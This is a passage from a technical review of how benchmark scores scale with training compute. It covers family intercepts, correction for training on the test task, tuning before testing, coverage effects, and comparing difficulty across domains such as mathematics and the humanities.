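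skill = family intercept + β1 × log(N) + β2 × log(D) + β3 × log(N) × log(D)

Sloth models a benchmark score as an S-curve in a weighted sum of skills, with a floor for guessing. It also replaces compute C with the two quantities that determine it, parameters N and tokens D, so two models with the same C can have different expected scores. This helps with overtrained models.

The researchers tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, or 53 when they counted instruction-tuned versions separately. They included only the smallest model of a test family when fitting the regression, then predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth often predicted better than the alternatives, including one that used compute with family intercepts. It also did as well as or better than a version without shared skills, which supports the idea that a few skills account for scores on many benchmarks. On some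 benchmarks, an intercept common to all families gave similar errors. In those domains, differences in training recipe presumably matter less, and a pooled baseline is safer.

A regression that needs only one model per family has to assume the family's slope rather than measure it. If a developer's data mix makes its large models unusually good at mathematics, testing one small model won't show it.

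Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep the shared slopes and add error estimates. They tie each skill to an anchor benchmark that measures only that skill. Using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, they settled on four skills, anchored by MATH (competition mathematics), IFEval (following instructions), HellaSwag and BBH. These are the estimated effects on each skill, with standard errors in brackets.

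| Skill | log(N) | log(D) | log(N) × log(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.02) |
| Following instructions | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| Common sense | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Logic and language puzzles | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) | 0.01 (0.05) |

If we raise the compute of a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens tenfold, increasing both in the same proportion, these estimates imply gains of about 1.4 units in both mathematics and common sense, 1.3 in the puzzles and 0.8 in following instructions, where a unit is one standard deviation of the differences between families. On this scale, mathematics responds to compute no more strongly than common sense does. But the unit depends on how much developers' recipes vary, so a skill looks less responsive if families differ widely in it. To convert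 a slope to logits, we multiply it by the weight that links the skill to a benchmark.

The larger change is that Cai and colleagues assume the families' intercepts are random draws from a bell curve, unrelated to how much compute a family used, whereas Sloth lets each intercept take whatever value fits best. This assumption makes the estimates more stable when families are small, but it lets comparisons between families influence the slope again. The slope can then include some of the benefit of better data, as it did with the single Llama line. The results depend heavily on the assumption because the 285 models come from 170 families, so at least 55 families have only one member.

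They left several larger models, including Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B, out of the fit and computed ranges meant to contain 95% of the true scores. Nearly all the ranges contained the true score. The widest were for two hard reasoning tests, GPQA and MuSR, where scores did not rise consistently with model size. Such ranges are useful for forecasting, but a regression can predict well even if its slope includes part of the training recipe's effect, as long as larger models continue to have better recipes.

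The two studies disagree about mathematics. In Sloth, the skill that covers mathematics benchmarks depends mainly on parameters and only slightly on tokens. Cai and colleagues find that tokens matter more, with a difference several times the standard error. The studies share some authors and data and differ mostly in how they define the skill, since Sloth's "reasoning" also includes logic puzzles and science questions. A skill's slope therefore seems to depend on which benchmarks define it. Both studies also fit the same slopes to base and fine-tuned models, so neither set of slopes is a compute-only baseline. Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work.

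### Is the main component just size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to the capability scores themselves. Construct validity is a psychology term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns argues that the dominant first component is a stand-in for model size. Across models ranging from tiny to huge, almost every benchmark score rises with size, so principal component analysis will find that shared rise first, whatever the benchmarks test.

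A second objection is that principal component analysis treats all variation in scores, including noise, as variation in capability. Quirks of a benchmark, such as an unusual answer format, therefore affect the capability scores, which may then transfer poorly to other benchmarks.

Kearns's alternative includes model size from the start, by making each capability depend on the logarithm of the parameter count. Each benchmark score then depends on the capabilities plus its own error. The data are scores for 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks, converted with a logit that allows for guessing. Kearns reports that the dominant factor disappears once the analysis includes size, and that the resulting capabilities predict scores on unseen tasks better than principal components do.

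Calling the general factor a stand-in for size may be slightly too strong. As Kearns recounts, Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor in 591 models, and parameter count explained only a quarter of its variation. The rest could reflect training tokens, data quality or fine-tuning. Kearns's own model doesn't account for these differences either, since it uses parameter count instead of compute and has no terms for families. It treats Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B as nearly equal in scale, although Llama-2-7B trained on almost seven times as many tokens.

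A first component that mostly tracks scale is acceptable for the baseline, but it means that most of the variation behind the 80% figure is the general rise with scale that every domain shares. The differences between domains are largely in the smaller components, where the link with compute is weaker and benchmark noise makes up more of the remaining variation. A study that compares domains should follow Kearns in entering scale directly and giving each benchmark its own error, but it should use compute as the measure of scale and include an intercept for every family.

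### When to pool

A single line through all families is fine for a rough forecast, but it should not supply a slope for the baseline.

Fitting one family alone makes sense if it has at least five models, all trained with the same recipe, that span a wide range of compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest five as the minimum for extrapolating from a single family, but they found that meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Their fits to Qwen1.5 and to OPT each extrapolated accurately on one task and failed on another.

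When families have two to four models each, pooling them in one regression with a separate intercept for each family and a shared slope is better. The families should have similar grades for targeting in the domain, and their separate slopes should agree within their errors. If the slopes clearly disagree, the result should be given as a range of slopes. Single-model families can be left out.

The number of models matters less than how far apart they are within each family. The standard error of a shared slope is roughly

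s / √(sum of squared distances of log10(C) from each family's mean)

where s is the typical scatter of the logits around the lines. Suppose s is 0.2, about what HumanEval's 164 problems produce by chance, and we want a standard error of 0.1. Three models spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute contribute 2 to the sum, so two such families are enough. If each family covers only a tenfold range, it contributes 0.5, and we need eight families, or 24 models.

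Ruan and colleagues offer shorter lists of models, and in their tests 12 well-chosen models did nearly as well as all 47, while random choices did much worse. But they chose those models to predict task performance from capability scores, which requires varied training recipes. Their list of eight includes two Phi models, and their list of 12 includes three DeepSeek-Coder models. A baseline needs models that vary in compute and whose training was targeted as little as possible, so the Phi and DeepSeek-Coder models are among the first to drop.

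The midpoint needs a stricter rule than the slope. It should come from only the families with the lowest targeting grades, even if just one or two qualify, because averaging the family intercepts would include the average developer's targeting in the baseline.

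## Correcting for task data hidden in pretraining

Keeping only the families with low targeting grades leaves few models, most of them old. The alternative is to also include models with higher grades and correct for the targeting. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues developed the main correction method.

Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's kind of question in training, but not the questions themselves. For example, the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining documents to look more like question answering. This differs from contamination, where the test questions leak into the training data, so searching a corpus for those questions won't reveal training on the test task.

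Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on task data acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and correct for it by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. They compare this to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

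### The gap between older and newer models

The regression outlined in the first section covers 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. In full, it is

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log(C) − c) + θ × N

where r is the accuracy of guessing, α is the slope and c is the log of the compute at which scores start to rise above chance, called the onset here. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

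That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data, the difference was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the tuning than newer ones, and many that had scored at chance level made double-digit improvements. The newer models gained little, as they would if they had already learned from similar data.

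The exact cutoff date matters little. The lead was 6 to 7 points on MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K with a cutoff in either September 2023 or January 2024. When the models are divided by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This lead also shrank to about a point or less after tuning.

A real difference could still exist even though the measured one was not statistically significant. In a separate causal analysis, the researchers estimated how much of the newer models' advantage came from anything other than task training. The estimate for GSM8K was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real improvement of up to about 6 points. The MMLU estimate was −0.4 with a standard error of 0.9, which leaves room for an improvement of only about 1.5 points.

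### How to make the adjustment

1. Choose data that teaches the type of task. For MMLU, the researchers used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they combined two mathematical datasets, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, with about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens).
2. Fine-tune every model on the whole set. They made three passes through the data and used a learning rate of 2 × 10^−5 for models below 10 billion parameters and 2 × 10^−6 for larger ones. Some smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, got worse at the higher rate, so they also received the lower one.
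3. Test all the models again with the original prompts and scoring.
4. Refit the curve to the new scores.

Three passes through the mathematics data come to 600 million tokens. That is 0.2% of the tokens in Pythia's pretraining and 0.03% of those in Llama 2's, so C does not need to change. Tuning still takes a lot of compute for an evaluator. It took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors to tune all the models, compared with about 400 hours for the tests.

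There is enough task data if task training has saturated, meaning that more data would no longer help. Two models then end up equally prepared, even if only one of them saw task data in pretraining. The evidence for saturation has to be indirect because nobody can measure that earlier exposure directly. Scores should stop rising as the number of examples grows, and the conclusion should hold when the tuning settings change. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried five learning rates on the MMLU data and gave only the newer models the best of the five. Even then, the newer models only went from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead.

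The researchers also treat the older models' catching up as evidence of saturation. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument partly circular. If the older models catch up, the researchers can conclude that the newer ones had only had more task training, and if they don't, that the tuning data may have been inadequate. A real improvement in the newer models would therefore be hard to recognise.

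The researchers applied this to five harder benchmarks, reusing the models they had already tuned and collecting no new data. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Before tuning | After tuning | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
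| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the tuning data didn't suit the last two tests. Most of its multiple-choice examples had four options, so the models had little practice with the letters after D. To check this, they removed six wrong options from every MMLU Pro question. The gap then fell from 4.9 points before tuning to 1.6 after, and was no longer significant. They point out that MATH Level 5 has many more typeset equations than the tuning data, but they didn't run a similar check for it. The remaining lead there could be a real improvement.

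### Creating the advantage and removing it

The researchers also tested the method on an advantage they had created. They took older models with at least 7 × 10^21 FLOPs of pretraining and fine-tuned a copy of each for one pass through the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' real lead. The larger gap makes sense because every copy had task training, while some newer models may not have had any. The researchers then tuned both groups fully, and the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

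This is good evidence that the tuning saturates, but both rounds used the same data. A developer who mixes task data into pretraining may use different material and get a different effect. To see whether newer models resemble older ones with added tuning, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using only compute and accuracy. When the older models were untuned, it was right 65% of the time for MMLU and 74% for GSM8K. After the older models were tuned on 64,000 examples, it was right only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. With so few models, this test could easily miss a modest difference.

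### Changing only the format

In the most informative experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed how the models answer. Testers normally score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by completion and MMLU by answer letter. The researchers rewrote the first two tests in MMLU's format and rescored MMLU by completion.

| Benchmark | Gap with completion | Gap with letters | Gap with letters after tuning |
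|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | – |

On these three tests, the gaps between newer and older models are significant only when the models answer by letter and before they are tuned. The newer models' advantage therefore comes mostly from being better at choosing a letter. If they had memorised leaked answers or knew more, they should have done better in either format.

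Completion scoring therefore removes most of the hidden advantage on knowledge tests without any tuning. It doesn't work for GSM8K because the model has to write out a solution. The format experiment can't show how much of the 19-point lead on GSM8K comes from familiarity with the layout and how much from practice at solving problems.

The last column of the table shows that tuning data the researchers had chosen for MMLU closed the gap on two other tests. The data needs to match the type of task, but it can come from a different subject.

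### What tuning does to the curve

Tuning changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during tuning. At each point, they estimated the onset and fitted a straight line to accuracy against log compute, using R² to measure the fit.

| Benchmark | Examples seen | Onset (FLOPs) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 |
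| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10^21 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 0.86 |

The line fits better largely because the flat stretch at chance level shrinks. On MMLU, the onset, where scores start to rise above chance, moves from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. This supports the scoring section's suggestion that MMLU's sudden rise partly reflects models learning to handle the test. On both tests, the onset was still falling at the last checkpoint, so even 64,000 or 320,000 examples may not have been enough. The full tuning sets were larger, and the models trained on them three times.

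Tuning also shrinks the differences between model families. Before tuning, all the Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Qwen 1.5 outperformed both Pythia and Llama 2 at similar compute. After tuning, the three families followed much the same curve. This fits the grades in the section on choosing base models, where Qwen 1.5 was the only one of the three graded high for targeting.

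Progress over time also looks smaller after tuning. The researchers plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute, first for the older models and then for all of them, and measured the area between the two lines. Tuning reduced that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Most of the apparent gain in efficiency after November 2023 therefore came from training on task data. The newest models tested date from mid-2024, so the result doesn't show how efficient later ones are.

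### Tuning every model before every test

If unequal preparation distorts scores, removing it should also make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned. They tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 tuned models.

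They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank all the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76, and 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks agreed more closely. This means two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a weaker kind of preparation, raised the average only to 0.61.

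Principal component analysis shows the same pattern. The first component explained 70% of the variation in scores before tuning and 86% after, and models trained with more pretraining compute scored higher on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components found in untuned scores may partly reflect how much task data each model had seen. If so, some of the apparent differences between model families in mathematical or coding ability, which observational scaling laws treat as separate capabilities, are due to different exposure to task data.

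Much of the agreement comes from comparing small models with large ones, which is the objection Kearns raised about the first component. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since similar models are hard to rank, but scale clearly doesn't explain every difference that remains after tuning.

The choice of benchmarks also favours the method. Zhang and colleagues needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and they dropped five on which tuning failed to help more than a fifth of the models. None of the remaining 24 benchmarks covers programming.

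Another result makes it less likely that the tuning itself created the agreement. The researchers measured how well untuned base models predicted text from 2025, which was too new to be in their training data. The models' ranking on this measure predicted their benchmark ranking after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Tuning therefore seems to reveal something already present in the base models.

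Agreement on rankings is not enough for comparing domains, though. Models can rank in the same order in two domains with very different slopes and midpoints, because the same ranking only requires scores to rise with compute in both.

### What equal tuning measures

The main objection to using tuned scores for the baseline is that they reflect how well a model performs after someone teaches it the task, whereas untargeted scores reflect what it learned from general text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their adjusted curves describe specialist models, and Zhang and colleagues call the tuned score a model's "potential".

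In the equation from the first section, the baseline requires the effect of targeting to be close to zero. Tuning instead gives every model the same large amount of targeting. If this added the same number of logits at every scale, it would change the intercept but not the slope. Comparisons between families would then be fair, and so would comparisons of slopes between domains. But midpoints would still depend on how much each domain gained from tuning.

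The onsets in the table above suggest that the apparent difficulty of mathematics relative to knowledge depends heavily on the amount of tuning data. Before tuning, the GSM8K onset requires 1.7 times as much compute as the MMLU onset. After tuning on 64,000 examples of each kind, it requires 7.5 times as much. If the mathematics models get 320,000 examples and the MMLU models still get 64,000, the ratio falls to 2.3. The exact ratios are uncertain because the estimates have no error ranges.

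Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that MMLU's training data is largely reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. Tuning on that data mostly teaches a model how to answer, so the adjusted score remains a fairly close measure of what the model already knew. GSM8K's training data consists of math problems, so tuning on it probably improves the skill being tested. An adjusted score is therefore a reasonable substitute for an untargeted one on MMLU but not on GSM8K.

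Tuning can still help to estimate an untargeted score. In the causal model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use, a model gains less from tuning if it has already had task training. The shortfall in its gain, compared with an untargeted model of the same compute, therefore estimates the effect of the hidden training:

hidden effect = gain of untargeted model − gain of suspect model

Suppose tuning raises an untargeted model from 10% to 45%, while a suspect model with the same compute goes from 33% to 47%. In logits, the gains are 2.00 and 0.59, so the estimated effect of the hidden task data is the difference, 1.41. Subtracting this from the suspect model's original score in logits gives a corrected score of about 11%, close to the untargeted model's 10%. The calculation assumes that the effects add up in logits and that both models end up fully trained on the task. It also requires an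 untargeted model of similar compute, and these are scarcest at large scales.

Untargeted scores are the right choice for measuring how much a domain improves as a by-product of general training, or for forecasting progress in domains that developers have neglected. Tuned scores are better for comparing families whose training data is unknown, choosing a model to adapt, or estimating how much a domain might improve if developers focused on it. A study of difficulty should report both curves where it can. If mathematics looks hard before tuning but easy after it, the models lacked task data more than they lacked compute.

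### Domains without task data

Many domains have no training set of suitable questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that this is less of a problem if developers don't have such data either, because there is then little hidden training to correct for. Correction is difficult when a developer has task data that outside researchers can't obtain.

Borrowed data is the simplest option when the main worry is that a model may not know the test format. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used it to test models whose developers had removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data. The models did badly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, but the filter might also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions. The developers therefore tuned the models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after filtering out the biology. This didn't consistently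 improve scores on general knowledge tests, and the developers concluded that the models lacked the biology knowledge and weren't just unfamiliar with the format. The models had already seen the Flan instruction data in pretraining, which probably explains why more practice helped so little.

This check suits a baseline well because the model learns how to answer from the extra data without learning the domain. The original scores can be kept if they barely change, but if they rise sharply, the domain needs either completion scoring or a curve based on format-tuned models.

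Borrowed data is riskier when answers require long reasoning. Wang and Heckel tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. They propose tuning on the test questions instead, without the answers. They first use reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer to teach the model the format. The model then answers each of the other questions several times, and the training rewards answers that agree with the majority.

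On MATH500, changing the first example altered the results by less than 1%. Learning from the test questions could inflate the scores, so Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the test and scored them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. Wang and Heckel also applied the method to MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark with no training set in which models diagnose clinical cases. Base models did poorly at first, but after this tuning their accuracy was comparable to doctors'.

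This method is limited as a baseline because a majority vote is useful only if a model's most common answer is often right. Wang and Heckel say that this kind of training can fail when a model lacks minimum competence, which is why they begin with the worked example. The smallest models on a ladder may still gain nothing while the larger ones improve, which would make the slope too steep. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as a number or a diagnosis, so it doesn't work for essays and is awkward when the answers are programs.

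When none of these options works, the untuned scores of the least targeted model families are still the best estimate. Loss on text from the domain that is newer than the models' training data can serve as a second measure. Zhang and colleagues' results support using this loss to rank base models, but the loss can't give the midpoint of an accuracy curve.

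## Comparing domains and inferring difficulty

Fitted curves show which of two domains responds more weakly to compute. To conclude that this domain is harder, we need four assumptions:

1. Developers did not target either domain in training.
2. General text covers the two domains about equally well.
3. The benchmarks test both domains at comparable levels.
4. The curves keep their shape beyond the compute of the tested models.

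If all four hold, the domain with the weaker response is harder to learn from general text. A weaker response can mean a later midpoint or a shallower slope. The conclusion has to specify which, because the two can rank domains differently, as they did for the invented domains K and M.

### Hidden targeting

Developers have targeted mathematics and code in almost all recent models, and the corrections in the previous section are imperfect. But we know that targeting makes a domain look easier, because it raises scores. If mathematics has a later midpoint than history even though developers worked harder on mathematics, the gap would be even wider without that work. If mathematics has the earlier midpoint, we can't tell which domain is harder until someone corrects for the targeting.

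This argument doesn't work for slopes, because task data will flatten a slope if it helps small models most and steepen it if developers added the data mainly to their larger models.

### How much text there is

Performance in a domain may improve slowly with training compute because people have written little about the domain. This slowness reflects the training corpus and could change if people wrote more.

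The clearest evidence comes from regional varieties of English. Held and colleagues tested models on the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words per variety, sampled in the same way in each country. The varieties should therefore be about equally difficult, apart from how much similar text the models had seen. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap to US English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canadian English but grew by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. Across ten varieties, having ten times as many English speakers online was associated with a 0.3 to 0.4% better slope.

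The number of speakers had no clear relation to the varieties' starting levels. Scarce text seems to have affected mainly the slope. This complicates using a baseline, because ideally scarce text would lower a domain's whole curve without changing its slope.

The effect is small. By this estimate, a variety with a hundredth as many speakers would fall behind by about 0.7% per tenfold increase in compute, or 3.5% over a 100,000-fold increase. But regional varieties share most of their vocabulary and grammar with US English, so models can learn much of what they need from other text. Organic chemistry overlaps less with other text, so a shortage of chemistry text would probably slow models' improvement more. The number of people online is also only a rough proxy for the amount of text.

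We should correct for coverage, the amount of training text about a domain, when we claim that the domain would be hard however much people wrote about it. But a forecast of which skills will improve as a by-product of general training should include the effect of coverage, because future models will probably train on much the same text.

### Changing the mixture at fixed compute

The direct test of coverage is to train models with the same compute and recipe but different shares of text about the domain, such as 1%, 3% and 10%. Doing this at several compute budgets allows a fit of the form

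logit score = intercept + slope × log10(C) + coverage effect × log10(share)

We can then compare two domains at the same share. If the gap between them disappears, coverage explains it. If the gap remains, the domains themselves probably differ. The slope may also change with the share, as the regional Englishes suggest, so the fit should allow for that.

Existing experiments are coarser because they replace the whole corpus. Held and colleagues trained on the Common Pile (openly licensed text with many academic and legal documents), DCLM (filtered web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages plus synthetic rewrites). They calculated loss over each answer's letter and text together. Compared with scoring by letter alone, this gave almost the same best accuracy on MMLU (81.3% against 82.0%), but scale explained far more of the variation in loss (R² of 0.61 against 0.28).

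The table shows how much higher the loss was than on MMLU's science and technology questions, first at 10^18 FLOPs and then at 10^20.

| Corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% → 5% or less | 16% → 5% or less | 19% → 5% or less |
| DCLM | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

The training corpus can reverse the difficulty ranking of two domains. At 10^18 FLOPs, the "other" subjects, which include health and business, look harder than the social sciences for models trained on the Common Pile and easier for models trained on DCLM. The questions, architecture and compute are the same, so the difference must come from the training text. At 10^20 FLOPs, the humanities still trail by 12% with DCLM but by only about 4 or 5% with the other two corpora.

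However, every gap shrank on every corpus. Held and colleagues conclude that differences between academic subjects narrow with enough compute, and their data support this up to 10^20 FLOPs. The size of a gap among small models therefore depends more on the corpus than on the subjects, but the narrowing seems more general.

The Apple team's C4 models, which scored at chance in mathematics and code, are a more extreme case. A compute curve for them would make both domains look impossible. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* attributes these scores to a lack of suitable training text. But the team's main mixture also included solved mathematics problems, so the two sets of models differ in how targeted their training data was as well as in what it covered.

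*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, 2025) examined how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on another. The pretraining data determined this relationship, while model size, the tokenizer and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect. If the texts come from different domains, the relationship measures the domains' relative difficulty, so this is strong evidence that comparisons of difficulty between domains depend on the pretraining corpus.

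Experiments that vary the mixture also have two weaknesses. At fixed compute, adding text about one domain means removing other text, which can also affect scores. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that models trained with a lot of code did worse on everyday language. The second weakness is that giving domains equal shares of the training text doesn't guarantee equal coverage. A page that explains how to balance a chemical equation teaches more chemistry than a news story about a chemical company, yet a topic classifier might count both as chemistry.

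### Benchmarks at different levels

Comparing a graduate history exam with a school chemistry quiz will make history look harder than chemistry. Using a single benchmark for both subjects doesn't solve this problem, as the Apple team's results for individual MMLU subjects show.

The R² values measure how well a model's accuracy in one subject predicts another score, which appears to be its accuracy on MMLU as a whole. They don't measure how well compute predicts accuracy. High-school biology has an R² of 0.98, so a model's biology score almost determines its overall score. The R² is 0.40 for college chemistry and 0.24 for global facts.

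| Subject | R² at school level | R² at college level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics (elementary school and college) | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Computer science | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Chemistry | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Physics | 0.70 | 0.44 |

In chemistry and physics, the level of the questions matters as much as the subject. Scores on school chemistry questions follow the overall score fairly closely, but scores on college chemistry questions don't. Researchers who used only the college chemistry test could easily conclude that chemistry behaves unlike other sciences.

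Noise explains some of the low values, since college chemistry and global facts have only 100 questions each. But computer security and US foreign policy also have 100 questions, and both have an R² of 0.97. Many of the Apple models were probably still scoring near chance on college chemistry, which leaves no trend to fit. A subject with a low R² could therefore still improve with more compute. Professional law, the largest subject, with more than 1,500 questions, has an R² of exactly zero, which looks more like a failed fit than a real result.

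Averages hide these differences. Held and colleagues used a science and technology group as their reference, which combines subjects such as high-school biology and college chemistry. The group's curve can rise smoothly even if scores in some of its subjects barely change.

### Putting domains on a common scale

To compare domains fairly, we need a measure of each question's difficulty that doesn't come from the models being tested. We can then compare the domains' curves on questions of equal difficulty.

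**Human success rates.** If 60% of people answer a chemistry question correctly and 60% answer a history question correctly, we can treat the two as equally hard. With such rates for every question, the fit becomes

logit score = domain intercept + slope × log10(C) − weight × human difficulty

The domain intercept then reflects how hard the domain is for models beyond how hard it is for people. But the result depends on which people took the test. People who sit a chemistry exam have usually studied chemistry, so a question that 60% of them get right is harder than one that 60% of the public gets right. Ideally, the same people would answer the questions in both domains and would have similar training in each.

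METR used human completion time to compare software tasks with computer use and self-driving. This measure works for tasks that have no common format or scoring rule, but it treats long tasks as hard tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) gives the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every sum is right. The exercise takes longer than a single addition and leaves more room for error, but it needs no more mathematical ability. Completion time also works poorly for factual questions, because people either know the answer within seconds or don't know it at all.

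**Rated task demands.** Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics that rate what a question requires on a scale from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover the question's length and how unusual it is, which can affect a model's score without changing the abilities the question requires. For example, a question about where someone with a false belief will look for a marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate scale from 0 to 100 measures how hard the answer is to guess.

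Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and checked its ratings against human ones. They estimated the abilities of 15 language models from their success at each level. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models that write out long chains of reasoning did better on scales such as logical and quantitative reasoning. Many of these models had post-training, so the results are not a baseline, but researchers could use the same ratings to sort questions for base models.

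Comparing chemistry questions rated 3 for knowledge with history questions rated 3 would remove the most obvious differences in exam level. This comparison assumes that a 3 means the same in both subjects, and human success rates could help us check this. A language model might also rate questions as more demanding in subjects where it is weak, and matching questions by rating would then remove some of the difference we are trying to measure.

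### Curves that cross

Two curves with different slopes cross somewhere, so a domain that is harder at one level of compute can be easier at another. Held and colleagues found such crossings within the range they tested. Among models trained on the Common Pile, loss was at first higher on Singaporean than on Nigerian English, but the order reversed at 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. Among models trained on DCLM, the order of Canadian and Sri Lankan English reversed at 3 × 10^19 FLOPs.

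The same thing could happen with academic subjects. Held and colleagues fitted the ratio of two losses with a power law:

loss in domain A / loss in domain B = γ × C^Δβ

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the domains' rates of improvement. The formula allows the ratio to cross 1. If we extend the trends in the table of corpora, loss on the humanities falls below loss on science and technology at about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs for the Common Pile and Nemotron-CC, and at about 10^23 for DCLM. These estimates are rough because they use only the two end points for each corpus, but they show that shrinking gaps can imply crossing points several hundredfold apart in compute. The gaps may also close and stay closed instead of reversing.

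A ranking is safest when limited to the compute range of the tested models, for example "the humanities lag behind science up to 10^20 FLOPs." Held and colleagues interpret a difference in slopes only if a resampling test finds its sign statistically significant. For a claim about larger models, both domains should pass the held-out test from the section on fitting.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether knowledge or reasoning benefits more from scale. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested 12 base models from two families, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion). Accuracy on MMLU's mathematics questions, which Marín classes as a knowledge task, stayed at 19 to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although loss on the same questions fell by 31% between the smallest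 and largest OPT models. Accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín interprets the flat scores as a ceiling on knowledge in these models.

They look more like a floor than a ceiling. Only OPT-30B, at roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOPs, is well past the onset that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated for older models on MMLU. The Pythia models they tested also improved with scale after fine-tuning, which a fixed ceiling would have prevented.

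The measurements are also weak. Marín used 250 questions per task. In a separate experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models score 44% and 50% on MMLU, more than twice the main result. All of that experiment's MMLU scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so it may have used as few as 16 questions.

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They tested 15 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, and had each model answer both immediately and after reasoning step by step. They used accuracy on the immediate answers as the measure of knowledge, and the gain from step-by-step reasoning as the measure of reasoning.

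| Model | Immediate answer | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | −3.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 1.5 |
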